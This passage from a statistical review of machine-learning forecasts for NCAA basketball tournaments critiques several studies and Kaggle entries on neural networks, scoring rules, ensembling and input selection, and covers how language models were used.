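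| Transformer | Log loss | 73.63% | 0.8473 | 0.1638 | 4.5% | 6.2% |
| Transformer | Brier score | 72.95% | 0.8426 | 0.1609 | 2.9% | 3.1% |

The transformer trained on log loss had the best AUC, and the LSTM trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score. Habib recommends the LSTM for contests that score probabilities but, in a separate table, recommends the transformer for "leaderboard ranking", so a Kaggle entrant could use the paper to support either choice.

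The networks' Brier scores differ by at most 0.0049. Habib used the 2024 season for validation, whose men's and women's tournaments had 134 games, including the preliminaries. If two networks' forecasts typically differ by five percentage points, the standard error of the gap between their Brier scores over 134 games is about 0.0035. The largest gap is then 1.4 standard errors, and changing the training loss made a difference of less than one standard error. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst networks is about one game.

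Inconsistencies in the paper add to the doubt. The transformer trained on log loss has a Brier score of 0.1667 in the text and 0.1638 in the table. That difference of 0.0029 is as large as the apparent benefit of training the transformer on the Brier score. The other transformer's AUC is 0.8305 in the text and 0.8426 in the table. Habib also gives the batch size, the number of games the network processes before each adjustment, as 128 in one place and 32 in another. For Elo's rating system, the paper mistakenly cites a 1978 article about measuring a protein in chickens, which has a co-author named Elo.

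### Which games, and compared with what

It isn't clear which games produced these scores. Out of 134 games, 98 correct picks would be 73.13% and 99 would be 73.88%, so none of the four accuracies is possible. Counting both versions of each game doesn't produce them either. The accuracies could be averages over several training runs, but Habib doesn't mention any.

The calibration errors are also odd, because most are well below what even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically get. With 134 games in ten bins, that would be an ECE of about 8%, or 6% if both versions of each game count. Either Habib's scores cover many more games than the 2024 tournaments, or Habib used very few bins.

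The reported scores appear to come from the same games that guided the design of the networks, since 2024 is the only held-out season in the paper. Habib compared learning rates, network sizes and amounts of dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) by their results on that season. Validation results also determined when training stopped and which version of each network to keep. Suppose twenty settings were equally good, and chance made their Brier scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.003. The best of the twenty would look about 0.006 better than the average, which is more than the whole range of scores in the table.

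Habib set out to forecast the 2025 tournaments but reports no scores for them. The tournaments had ended four months before the paper appeared, so their results could have provided a clean test.

The larger omission is a baseline. Habib writes that seed differences alone gave AUC scores "near historical benchmarks" but doesn't give the figures, and reports no score for logistic regression, boosted trees or an Elo rating on the same games.

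Other people's results give a rough idea of what simpler models can do. The logistic regression in *March Machine Learning Mania 2026*, trained only on seasons before each tournament, had a Brier score of 0.1716 over the tournaments from 2021 to 2025. Pleuss and Turner's best models averaged about 0.160 on past men's and women's tournaments. Habib's scores are in the same range. A single year's Brier score has a standard error of about 0.02, so a year with fewer upsets could easily explain a lead of 0.01 over the logistic regression. These comparisons give no reason to think the neural networks were better than simpler models, though they don't show that the networks were worse.

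### Training on log loss or on the Brier score

Log loss and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough network they would lead to the same forecasts. In theory, then, Habib is wrong to argue that log loss "does not directly optimize calibration" while the Brier score does.

Habib misreads the training curves in part of the argument. Log loss and the Brier score use different scales, so comparing their values doesn't show which is better calibrated. Habib nevertheless takes the lower number as a sign of better calibration, noting that the log loss started at around 0.55 while the Brier score stayed near 0.16.

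Still, two proper losses can lead to different networks when data are limited. Let p be the forecast and y the result (1 or 0). The pressure that a game puts on the network's log-odds is

log loss: p − y

Brier score: 2(p − y) × p(1 − p)

When a team with a 70% forecast loses, the gradient with respect to the logit, which determines how strongly training corrects the forecast, has a size of 0.70 under log loss and 0.29 under the Brier score. For a team with a 99% forecast, the figures are 0.99 and 0.02. A network trained on the Brier score therefore adjusts very little after its most confident mistakes, while one trained on log loss adjusts most after them. Which is better depends on whether those upsets reflect a pattern the network could learn or just bad luck.

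Habib's Brier-trained networks may have been less overconfident simply because Habib added a penalty for large weights, which keeps forecasts closer to 50%. The Brier score pushes a forecast toward the outcome at most half as strongly as log loss does, so the same penalty has at least twice the relative effect. A stronger penalty or temperature scaling might have made the networks trained on log loss less overconfident too. Temperature scaling would also have left the transformer's better AUC unchanged.

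Evidence from soccer also suggests that the choice of loss matters little. In *Player-Team Heterogeneous Interaction Graph Transformer for Soccer Outcome Prediction*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained the same network on squared error and on cross-entropy, the machine-learning name for log loss. The network predicted 203 of 389 test matches correctly with squared error and 199 with cross-entropy. Squared error let the network treat a draw as halfway between a win and a loss, an advantage it doesn't have in basketball, which has no draws.

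Training on the Brier score was at least a natural choice for a Kaggle entrant in 2025, because the contest used it to score entries. Habib says the leaderboard used log loss, but doesn't report the log loss of any of the four finished networks.

### What happened without each input

Habib also removed each group of inputs in turn and measured how much worse the forecasts became.

| Removed | Fall in AUC | Rise in Brier score |
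|---|---|---|
| Seed difference | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| Box-score averages | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| Elo rating | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| Team quality | 0.049 | 0.011 |

Team quality and Elo were the most important inputs, and seeds were the least. Removing either team quality or Elo raised the Brier score by about twice the gap between the best and worst networks, so by Habib's figures, the choice of inputs mattered more than the choice of network. This fits Lopez and Matthews's 2014 finding that adjusting efficiencies for opponents helped far more than adding terms to the model.

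The details are harder to believe. Elo and team quality both summarize the same regular-season results, so when one is removed, the other should make up for most of the loss, but removing either one makes the predictions much worse. Habib's list of inputs marks average points per game as "not included", yet the test removes a group of box-score averages. The paper also doesn't identify which of the four networks the test used.

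Seeds coming last means only that they add little to a model that already includes measures of team strength. In Kvam and Sokol's comparison, seeds alone predicted winners nearly as well as the rating systems did.

### Networks that read a sequence of games

Rios and colleagues tested an LSTM that predicts each NBA regular-season game from an actual sequence, the league's previous 9,840 games (eight full seasons). It picked the winner 72.35% of the time and had an AUC of 0.761, compared with 70.12% and 0.699 for logistic regression.

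This is better evidence for deep learning than Habib's study, but the comparison favours the LSTM. Apart from wins and losses, the inputs for each team mostly come from its most recent game. The logistic regression's predictions therefore depended largely on statistics from one game, while the LSTM had eight seasons to learn from. Season averages or an Elo rating would have given the logistic regression a summary of the same history.

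The description of the LSTM is also incomplete. Rios and colleagues write that the window contains the 9,840 games before the one to predict, and their list of inputs doesn't include team names. Taken literally, this means the network would get no information about which two teams were about to play. The window presumably includes a row for the upcoming game, but a team plays only about one in fifteen of the league's games, and without names it would still be hard for the network to connect one of a team's games to the next.

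Rios and colleagues don't report log loss or the Brier score, so the study can't show how good the LSTM's probabilities were. They compare its accuracy with a figure of about 55% for betting lines, but favourites win far more often than that. In the college tournaments that Kvam and Sokol examined, the team favoured by the point spread won 72.4% of the time.

A graph network instead treats teams as points and games as the links between them, so that information about one team can spread to its opponents and then to theirs. *Network analysis and link prediction in competitive women's basketball* (2026) cites a study in which such a network improved predictions of NBA games, and Habib proposes using one for the NCAA tournament. The idea is sensible, but a graph network would have to beat ratings fitted to a whole season, which already use chains of common opponents. When Wang and colleagues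 adapted a team graph from basketball to soccer, it predicted 46.92% of matches correctly, compared with 45.5% for always picking the home team.

Habib writes that recent Kaggle contests have increasingly favoured deep learning, but gives no evidence. Some good entries do use neural networks, including LaRock's in 2026, which had one among its five models. Pleuss and Turner chose boosted trees after 196 experiments, but the methods they list don't include a neural network, so their choice is little evidence for or against deep learning. *NCAA Bracket Prediction Using Machine Learning and Combinatorial Fusion Analysis* (2026) summarizes an earlier comparison in which logistic regression, boosted trees and neural networks were all among the best performers.

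### Pretrained models for small tables

A pretrained tabular model is a neural network that has already learned from many other data sets. The user supplies the past cases together with the new one, and the model makes a forecast without changing its weights, much as a chatbot can pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt. According to *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), these models now frequently beat boosted trees on small and medium-sized data sets. The usual advice until recently, to use boosted trees for a table with a few thousand rows, is therefore out of date.

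*TabArena* (2025), a continually updated benchmark, found in June 2025 that boosted trees were still strong, that ordinary neural networks had caught up when given more time and combined in ensembles, and that pretrained models excelled on smaller data sets. *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on one such pretrained model, ranks methods with Elo ratings based on how they compare across data sets. TabPFN-3 has a rating of 1638 without tuning, and a tuned ensemble of ordinary neural networks has 1482, which implies that TabPFN-3 would win about 71% of their comparisons. AutoGluon, which trains and combines many kinds of model, reached 1641 with a four-hour time limit. By September of that year, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) rated the next version 136 points above TabPFN-3 in one ranking and 505 points above it in another.

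There is some evidence that TabPFN's probabilities are also good. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) tested the model on numerical summaries of images and text. TabPFN had the best average rank for both log loss and calibration error, although logistic regression was slightly more accurate. TabPFN's calibration error without any adjustment was about as low as the other methods' after temperature scaling.

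These models do well on data sets like this one, with about 2,400 tournament games and a few inputs each, so they are likely to work better than an LSTM that reads two rows. But they may not improve much on logistic regression, because seeds, Elo ratings and fitted strengths all measure roughly the same thing, and a logistic curve already describes how a difference in strength affects the chance of winning. A more flexible model helps when the simple one misses patterns. In *March Machine Learning Mania 2026*, expanding the logistic regression from 13 inputs to 74 made its Brier score slightly worse, from 0.1716 to 0.1730, though averaging the two versions gave 0.1697.

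### The best case for deep learning

Deep learning is more useful when it can use data that team ratings leave out, such as which players are playing. A network that learns a description of each player could still use that description after the player transfers to another school.

*HoopMind* (2026) trained a neural network on 3.79 million NBA shots to predict whether a shot will go in. The network learns 16 numbers to describe each shooter and 8 for each defending team, and combines them with facts such as distance and time left. On 218,000 shots from a season not used in development, it had a log loss of 0.648, compared with 0.666 for a logistic regression without the player descriptions and 0.663 for the league's success rate from each zone of the court. Its calibration error was 1.6%. The test set is large enough that chance can't explain the differences in log loss.

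The gains are still modest. Giving every shot the average success rate, 47.5%, would produce a log loss of about 0.692, so the shot's zone alone accounts for around two-thirds of the network's improvement over that baseline. Predicting whether a shot goes in is also a very different task from predicting who wins a game.

Wang and colleagues predicted soccer match results from data on players. Their network represents each past match as a graph of players linked by passes and defensive actions, and averages over each player's last ten matches. It predicted 52.19% of results correctly, compared with 48.33% for the best of the five comparison networks. Without the player graphs, its accuracy fell to 48.59%.

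Some of that lead may come from choosing cut-offs on the test matches. The network produces a single number, and Wang and colleagues count anything below 4/7 as a home defeat and anything above 5/7 as a home win, with draws in between. When they divided the range into equal thirds, accuracy fell to 48.84%, close to the best rival's. They describe only a training set and a test set, with no separate matches for picking the cut-offs. The version trained on cross-entropy got 51.16%, which suggests the cut-offs don't explain the whole lead. The study reports only accuracy. All the rivals were neural networks, so a rating system or boosted trees might have done as well.

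College basketball has the data for a similar attempt, such as the plays that Google supplied to Kaggle's entrants in 2018. But rosters change every year and a team plays only about 30 games before the tournament, so a network would have fewer games to learn from for each player than in the NBA.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would assess the choice of model and the choice of data separately. It would first compare logistic regression, boosted trees, Habib's two networks and a pretrained model such as TabPFN-3.5 on the same inputs. It could then change the inputs to game-by-game histories or player data, with the best simple model on team ratings as the baseline.

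Each model would have to be trained and tuned only on seasons before the one it forecasts. Kaggle's files allow this for the 11 tournaments from 2014 to 2025, excluding 2020. Without the preliminaries and one men's game in 2021 that was never played, those tournaments had 1,385 men's and women's games. If two models' forecasts typically differed by five percentage points, the standard error of the difference between their Brier scores would be about 0.001. A real advantage of 0.003 would usually be detectable over that many games, but over the 134 games of 2024 it would be smaller than one standard error.

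Neural networks also need several training runs from different random starting weights, because a lucky run can make a design look better than it is. The researcher should report the average and spread of the results, and publish the game-by-game forecasts so that others can calculate both scores and check calibration. The researcher should also apply temperature scaling to every method or to none. First-round betting lines would be a useful final comparison for any network with player data, since bookmakers already account for injuries.

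## The 2026 contest: what strong entries had in common

The best-documented entries in the 2026 contest mainly used boosted trees and logistic regression. LaRock finished 21st of 3,485 with a Brier score of 0.1204, using five models, one of which was a neural network. Kim, who published the baseline notebook *March Machine Learning Mania 2026*, finished 92nd with a broader version of the project. Pleuss and Turner, the Beat Navy team, described their new model before the tournament. *NCAA Tournament Prediction Model* documents another entrant's forecasts for the men's games.

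| Entry | Place in 2026 | Model | Test on past tournaments |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaRock | 21st | Weighted average of five models | Six seasons from 2019 to 2025, each after training on earlier ones |
| Kim | 92nd | Average of two logistic regressions (in the baseline) | Five seasons from 2021 to 2025, each after training on earlier ones |
| Beat Navy | Not published | XGBoost | 2021 to 2025, after training on 2003 to 2019 |
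| *NCAA Tournament Prediction Model* | Not published | LightGBM averaged with logistic regression | 22 seasons from 2003 to 2025, each after training on all the others |

These entries have a lot in common, but the similarities don't show why they did well. Entrants who finish in the middle of the leaderboard rarely describe their methods, and many of them probably do the same things.

### Comparing teams and testing in order

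All four entries describe a game mainly by the differences between the two teams' figures. This helps tree models in particular, because a tree splits on one input at a time. If the teams' ratings are separate inputs, a tree needs many splits across both to capture the fact that the higher-rated team usually wins, whereas one split at zero on the difference captures most of it. Pleuss and Turner entered each team's figures separately up to 2024 and switched to differences for 2026.

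Entrants also have to stop a model from learning that the first-named team tends to win. LaRock, like Habib, listed every game twice, reversing the result and the sign of every difference in the second copy. Kim listed each game once and put the team with the lower ID number first. The ID numbers are unrelated to team strength, and the lower-numbered team had won 50.0% of the men's games and 50.5% of the women's.

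When each game is entered twice, a random test split is risky because it can put one copy in the training data and its mirror image in the test data. Testing by season avoids this, since both copies belong to the same season.

Season-forward validation also helps entrants who use historical win rates as inputs, because it keeps the results being forecast out of those rates. LaRock's inputs included how often each seed had beaten each other seed, over all years and over the last five and ten. For a fair test on 2023, those rates have to come from tournaments up to 2022. Otherwise the rate for 1 seeds against 16 seeds would already include Fairleigh Dickinson's 2023 win over Purdue.

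*NCAA Tournament Prediction Model* avoids that problem by taking its seed win rates from 1985 to 2002, before its first test season. But it tests the model by leaving out one season at a time, so the model for 2010 trains on tournaments from 2011 onwards. This doesn't test how well the model predicts future tournaments, although the write-up presents it that way. The harm is probably small if the relationship between efficiency and winning is stable, and larger if the game has changed.

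Forecasters can also be too strict about avoiding leakage. Kim's published run used 2026 games only up to day 93, in early February, because the men's and women's files both covered games only up to that day. Kim calls the cutoff "leakage-safe", but using games from late February and early March wouldn't be leakage either, since they are played before forecasts are due. Because the notebook weights recent games heavily, its 2026 ratings mostly reflected form from about six weeks before the tournament.

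The same run used models trained on every tournament up to 2025 to fill in Kaggle's practice file, which starts with the 2022 season. A leaderboard score for that file would partly measure how well the models fit games they were trained on.

### How many inputs a model needs

Pleuss and Turner built 144 inputs for their men's model and then cut them to 25, which improved the Brier score on the 2021 to 2025 tournaments from 0.1944 to 0.1871. They chose the inputs by permutation importance, which means shuffling one input's values among the games and measuring how much worse the forecasts become. Team quality, a strength rating fitted to the season's point margins, was five times as important as any other input.

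Pruning inputs makes sense with so little data. The men's tournaments from 2003 to 2019 had roughly 1,100 games, which is about eight games per input with 144 inputs and about 44 with 25.

The size of the improvement is less certain, because Pleuss and Turner ran about 196 experiments and judged them on the same five seasons. If 100 of the men's models were equally good, and chance made their Brier scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.002, the best would look about 0.005 better than the average, which is most of the gap between the pruned and full models. The real experiments overlap a lot, so the bias is probably smaller, but 0.1871 is still an optimistic estimate of how the model would do on new games. Setting one season aside until the end would have given a less biased but noisy estimate.

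*NCAA Tournament Prediction Model* scores five men's models on the same 1,445 games, which gives a better idea of how little the extra inputs add.

| Model | Log loss |
|---|---|
| Difference in seeds | 0.566 |
| Difference in Ken Pomeroy's adjusted efficiency margin | 0.545 |
| Logistic regression with five inputs | 0.547 |
| LightGBM with dozens of inputs | 0.542 |
| LightGBM and the five-input regression, averaged | 0.540 |

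A model using only the efficiency margin (offensive minus defensive efficiency) achieved four-fifths of the final model's improvement over seeds. The remaining gain of 0.005 is about 1.7 standard errors if the two models' forecasts typically differ by five percentage points. The entrant also tuned the final model on these games, which could have inflated the gain.

The entrant also removed groups of inputs from an earlier version of the model. Log loss rose by 0.0115 without the eight inputs that came mostly from other people's rankings, by 0.0071 without Pomeroy's figures and by 0.0045 without the Elo rating. It rose by only 0.0005 without the nine inputs on shooting, turnovers, rebounds and free throws, and by 0.0002 without the two on the coach. Removing eight inputs about players improved log loss by 0.0016.

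This agrees with Pleuss and Turner's result, and with Habib's a year earlier, that measures of overall team strength account for most of a forecast's accuracy. Box-score details add little because they already affected the scores used to compute the ratings.

### Why averaging helps

LaRock and Kim both averaged models, as did *March Madness ML*, a project for a separate contest at Carnegie Mellon University that combined XGBoost, LightGBM and logistic regression. For the Brier score, the benefit follows from a simple identity. If a blend gives weight w to forecast q₁ and 1 − w to forecast q₂, then

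Brier of blend = w × Brier₁ + (1 − w) × Brier₂ − w(1 − w) × average of (q₁ − q₂)²

The last term is the gain from averaging, and it depends only on how much the two forecasts differ from game to game. The gain is zero if the models always agree, and 0.0025 if two equally good models with equal weights typically differ by ten percentage points.

Kim's figures illustrate the identity. The two regressions scored 0.1716 (with 13 inputs) and 0.1730 (with 74), and a blend with 57% of the weight on the 13-input model scored 0.1697. The weighted average of the separate scores is 0.1722, so blending improved the score by 0.0025. This implies that the two models' forecasts differed by about ten percentage points in a typical game, which is a lot for regressions fitted to the same tournaments. Because the forecasts differed that much, the gap of 0.0013 between the models' scores is less than half a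 standard error over five seasons, so Kim's test doesn't show that 13 inputs are better than 74.

The identity guarantees only that a blend beats the weighted average of its members' scores, so the blend can still lose to its best member. *NCAA Bracket Prediction Using Machine Learning and Combinatorial Fusion Analysis* summarizes a 2015 study by Yuan and colleagues, which found that ensembles did not beat the best individual models of the NCAA tournament. LaRock's blend, however, beat all five of its members.

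LaRock let an optimiser choose the weights that gave the best Brier score in validation, separately for men and women.

| Model | Weight, women | Weight, men |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 43.9% | 0.1% |
| LightGBM | 34.0% | 58.4% |
| XGBoost | 10.7% | 18.4% |
| Logistic regression | 8.5% | 21.9% |
| HistGradientBoosting (another version of boosted trees) | 2.8% | 1.3% |

The neural network's weights, 43.9% for the women and 0.1% for the men, are weak evidence for LaRock's view that the women's game has non-linear patterns that tree models miss. Boosted trees are good at non-linear patterns, and the weights are very imprecise. Six seasons provide about 378 games each for men and women. If the neural network's forecasts typically differed by five points from those of the other models combined, its best weight would have a standard error of about 38 percentage points for the women and 45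 for the men. The gap between the two weights would then be smaller than its own standard error. Even if the forecasts differed by ten points, the gap would be only about 1.5 times its standard error.

The low weight on HistGradientBoosting, which LaRock plans to drop or rebuild, is imprecise in the same way. The model is so similar to LightGBM that the optimiser could probably have swapped much of their weight without making the predictions much worse. Equal weights are often safer when there are only a few hundred games to learn from.

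Averaging can also reduce noise within a single model. Boosted trees often use random samples of the games and inputs, so their forecasts can vary slightly between runs. LaRock reports that the tenth-placed entry in 2026 ran each model from six random starting points and averaged the results. If chance moved each run's forecasts by about two percentage points, averaging six runs would improve the expected Brier score by only about 0.0003, but it would require only extra computing time.

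### Combining ranks instead of probabilities

In their combinatorial fusion paper, Wu and colleagues trained five models: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest, XGBoost and a convolutional neural network. Each model ranked the games by how likely the first-named team was to win, and the researchers averaged these ranks instead of the models' probabilities. They then converted the averaged ranks into a single ranking of the 64 teams and picked the higher-ranked team in every game.

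In the 2024 men's tournament, this ranking got 47 of 63 games right (74.60%), compared with 46 (73.02%) for the best of ten public ranking systems. Averaging the same three models' probabilities instead of their ranks got 45 right. Differences of one or two games can't show which method is better.

Wu and colleagues combined logistic regression, the support vector machine and the neural network because that combination had most often beaten the best single model, in six of the previous ten years. That record could be due to chance. A combination with a 50% chance of beating the best single model each year would do so in at least six of ten years 38% of the time, and with dozens of candidates, it was even more likely that at least one would.

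Accuracy is also the wrong measure for a contest like Kaggle's. A ranking contains no probabilities, so it has no Brier score. Anyone entering a ranking would first have to convert differences in rank into probabilities, for example with a logistic regression on past tournaments. They would then have to check whether those probabilities beat a plain average of the models.

A related weakness is that the method's measure of diversity, "cognitive diversity", compares two models' scores only after sorting each set from highest to lowest. Suppose one model gives three games 90%, 60% and 30%, while another gives the same games 30%, 60% and 90%. The sorted lists are identical, so the models have zero cognitive diversity, although their forecasts for two of the games differ by 60 percentage points. A blend's Brier score depends on how the models differ on each game.

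### Why women's games are easier to forecast

Every entrant who reported both scores did much better on the women's games.

| Model | Games | Brier score, men | Brier score, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaRock | 2026 | 0.1417 | 0.0991 |
| Beat Navy | 2021–2025 | 0.1871 | 0.1336 |
| Kim, 13 inputs | 2021–2025 | 0.2000 | 0.1431 |
| Kim, 74 inputs | 2021–2025 | 0.1994 | 0.1463 |

LaRock's gap of 0.043 between men's and women's games is weak evidence on its own, because it comes from one tournament and is only a little more than one standard error. Kim's gap over five seasons is more than three standard errors, so women's games do seem to be easier to forecast.

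Forecasters do better on the women's games mainly because those games are more lopsided. They do so with less data, since Kaggle supplies no file of published rankings for women's teams. A perfect forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.188 if every favourite has a 75% chance of winning and 0.134 if every favourite has an 84% chance. These figures are close to Beat Navy's scores for the men's and women's games, respectively.

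Home court makes some of these games even more lopsided. Top seeds host the early rounds, so up to 32 of the 63 women's games have a home team, which is usually already the favourite. If home court is worth four points, an 8-point favourite with a 77% chance of winning becomes a 12-point favourite with an 86% chance.

Favourites probably also won more often than usual in 2026. LaRock's scores that year, in both the men's and women's tournaments, were about a quarter lower than the average scores of Pleuss and Turner's best models over the five previous tournaments. Some of that difference may be due to skill.

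Women's games don't necessarily need a separate model. If women's teams simply differ more in strength, the same curve can convert a 10-point advantage into the same win probability for men and women, and the women's forecasts will be more extreme because the advantages are bigger. But a gap of four places between seeds may represent a larger gap in strength among women's teams, so a model that uses seeds should be able to weight them differently for men and women.

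Kim's larger model shows how combining men's and women's games in one model can go wrong. It includes an input that marks men's games, but in a logistic regression this only adds a useless fixed amount to the log-odds of the team with the lower ID number. To treat men's and women's games differently, the regression would need separate weights for the differences in team strength.

The model also fills in the missing rankings for women's teams with a typical value. The regression can split the weight it gives a team's strength between rankings and other measures in men's games, but the rankings contribute nothing in women's games, so the remaining weights may be too small and the forecasts too close to 50%. That could explain why adding inputs worsened Kim's women's score from 0.1431 to 0.1463 but hardly changed the men's score, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

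Pleuss and Turner tried models that covered both tournaments but settled on separate ones, with their own Elo ratings and a version of the Rating Percentage Index for the women. But separate models each have fewer games to train on. Kim's data contain 1,449 men's games and 961 women's. A reasonable compromise is one model for the measures of strength that both tournaments share, with separate weights for seeds and home court.

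### Adjusting forecasts by hand

LaRock now argues that any change to the model's forecasts, even for an injury, makes the expected Brier score worse. LaRock has played and coached basketball, and used to be tempted to make such changes, for example by lowering a 1 seed's 93% chance against a 9 seed because upsets happen.

Let q be the model's forecast, p the true probability and a the adjustment. The change in the expected Brier score is

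(q + a − p)² − (q − p)² = a² − 2a(p − q)

LaRock's claim holds if the model is exactly right, because the change is then a². If the model is wrong, an adjustment improves the expected score whenever it is in the right direction and less than twice the model's error. For example, if the model's forecast is 70% and the true probability is 76%, any forecast between 70% and 82% has a better expected score.

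LaRock's example is still good advice. Lowering a 93% forecast just because upsets happen counts them twice, since the forecast already allows for an upset in 7% of such games. Against 1 seeds, 9 seeds have won 7 of 85 games, or 8%.

A model fitted to a season of results doesn't account for a player who was hurt last week. Silver Bulletin estimates that a top player can be worth 7 to 10 points a game, so losing one could turn a 5-point favourite into a 3-point underdog. The team's chance of winning would fall from 68% to 39%, and leaving the forecast at 68% would add about 0.08 to the expected Brier score for that game.

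*NCAA Tournament Prediction Model* makes this adjustment with a formula that compares the injured player's win shares, a statistic that divides a team's wins among its players, with those of a typical replacement on a team of that quality. The adjustment is reduced by 80% if the player has already missed more than half of the season, because the team's figures then reflect the absence. A formula is more consistent than a hunch, but it can be wrong. If a team is 25 points per 100 possessions better than average and loses a star with 0.25 win shares per 40 minutes, the formula lowers the team's rating by only about one point per 100 possessions, far less than Silver Bulletin's estimate implies.

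Adjusting a model's forecasts on a hunch helps only if the hunches are right often enough. Suppose a model is typically off by five percentage points in either direction, and a person adjusts its forecasts by three. The person has to choose the right direction at least 65% of the time to avoid making the forecasts worse on average. Few people could find out whether they do. Even if each adjustment was five points and exactly corrected the model's error, it would take about 1,000 adjusted games, or 100 years at ten adjustments a year, for the expected improvement to reach two standard errors.

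LaRock's rule is therefore a sensible default for someone with no record of successful adjustments. Pleuss and Turner tested three automatic adjustments on past games. They tried recalibrating the forecasts, pulling them towards 50%, and pushing them away from 50%, and each made the Brier score worse. This suggests that their model's forecasts were about as extreme overall as they should have been, but the tests didn't show whether the forecast for a particular team was right.

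### What language models contributed

In the entries described here, language models helped most clearly with programming. LaRock used them to write and debug code and to discuss the method, and says they caught errors and suggested new approaches. Kaggle published a starter notebook built around calls to Google's Gemini.

Language models had done more in another Kaggle contest that month. According to NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding*, three language-model agents wrote over 600,000 lines of code and ran 850 experiments for the first-place entry. The same approach needs more care in basketball, where each experiment can be tested on only a few hundred recent tournament games. As an agent runs more experiments on those games, the best result is likely to owe more to luck.

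Language models can also forecast the games directly. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026), language models forecast 59 games of the 2026 men's tournament before it began. One model wrote three scouting reports on each team, and the forecasting model then made nine forecasts per game, one for each pairing of the two teams' reports. In 29 of the 59 games, the nine forecasts disagreed on the winner, so a single forecast from the model would be an unreliable entry.

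The study examined the models' reasoning and did not measure their accuracy, so it provides no evidence that they forecast well. It does give a reason to be cautious when asking a chatbot which inputs to use. Reber and colleagues asked the model to predict which factual questions its forecasts would disagree about. Its predictions matched the actual disagreements less often than a random reshuffling of the same questions would have. For Iowa State against Kentucky, for example, it predicted a disagreement about free-throw shooting, while one of the actual disagreements was about turnovers that Iowa State had forced in an earlier game.

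Nobody seems to have published scores for language models' forecasts of the 2026 NCAA tournament. The closest scored evidence comes from that summer's soccer World Cup. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* found that four models made similar forecasts and could not beat the betting market. The models differed more in calibration and betting discipline.

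A forecaster can be good without beating the market, but entrants can already copy the market's forecasts for first-round games from the odds. Language models would add more to an ensemble if they used information that ratings and odds don't reflect, but there is little sign of that when their forecasts resemble one another and don't beat the market.
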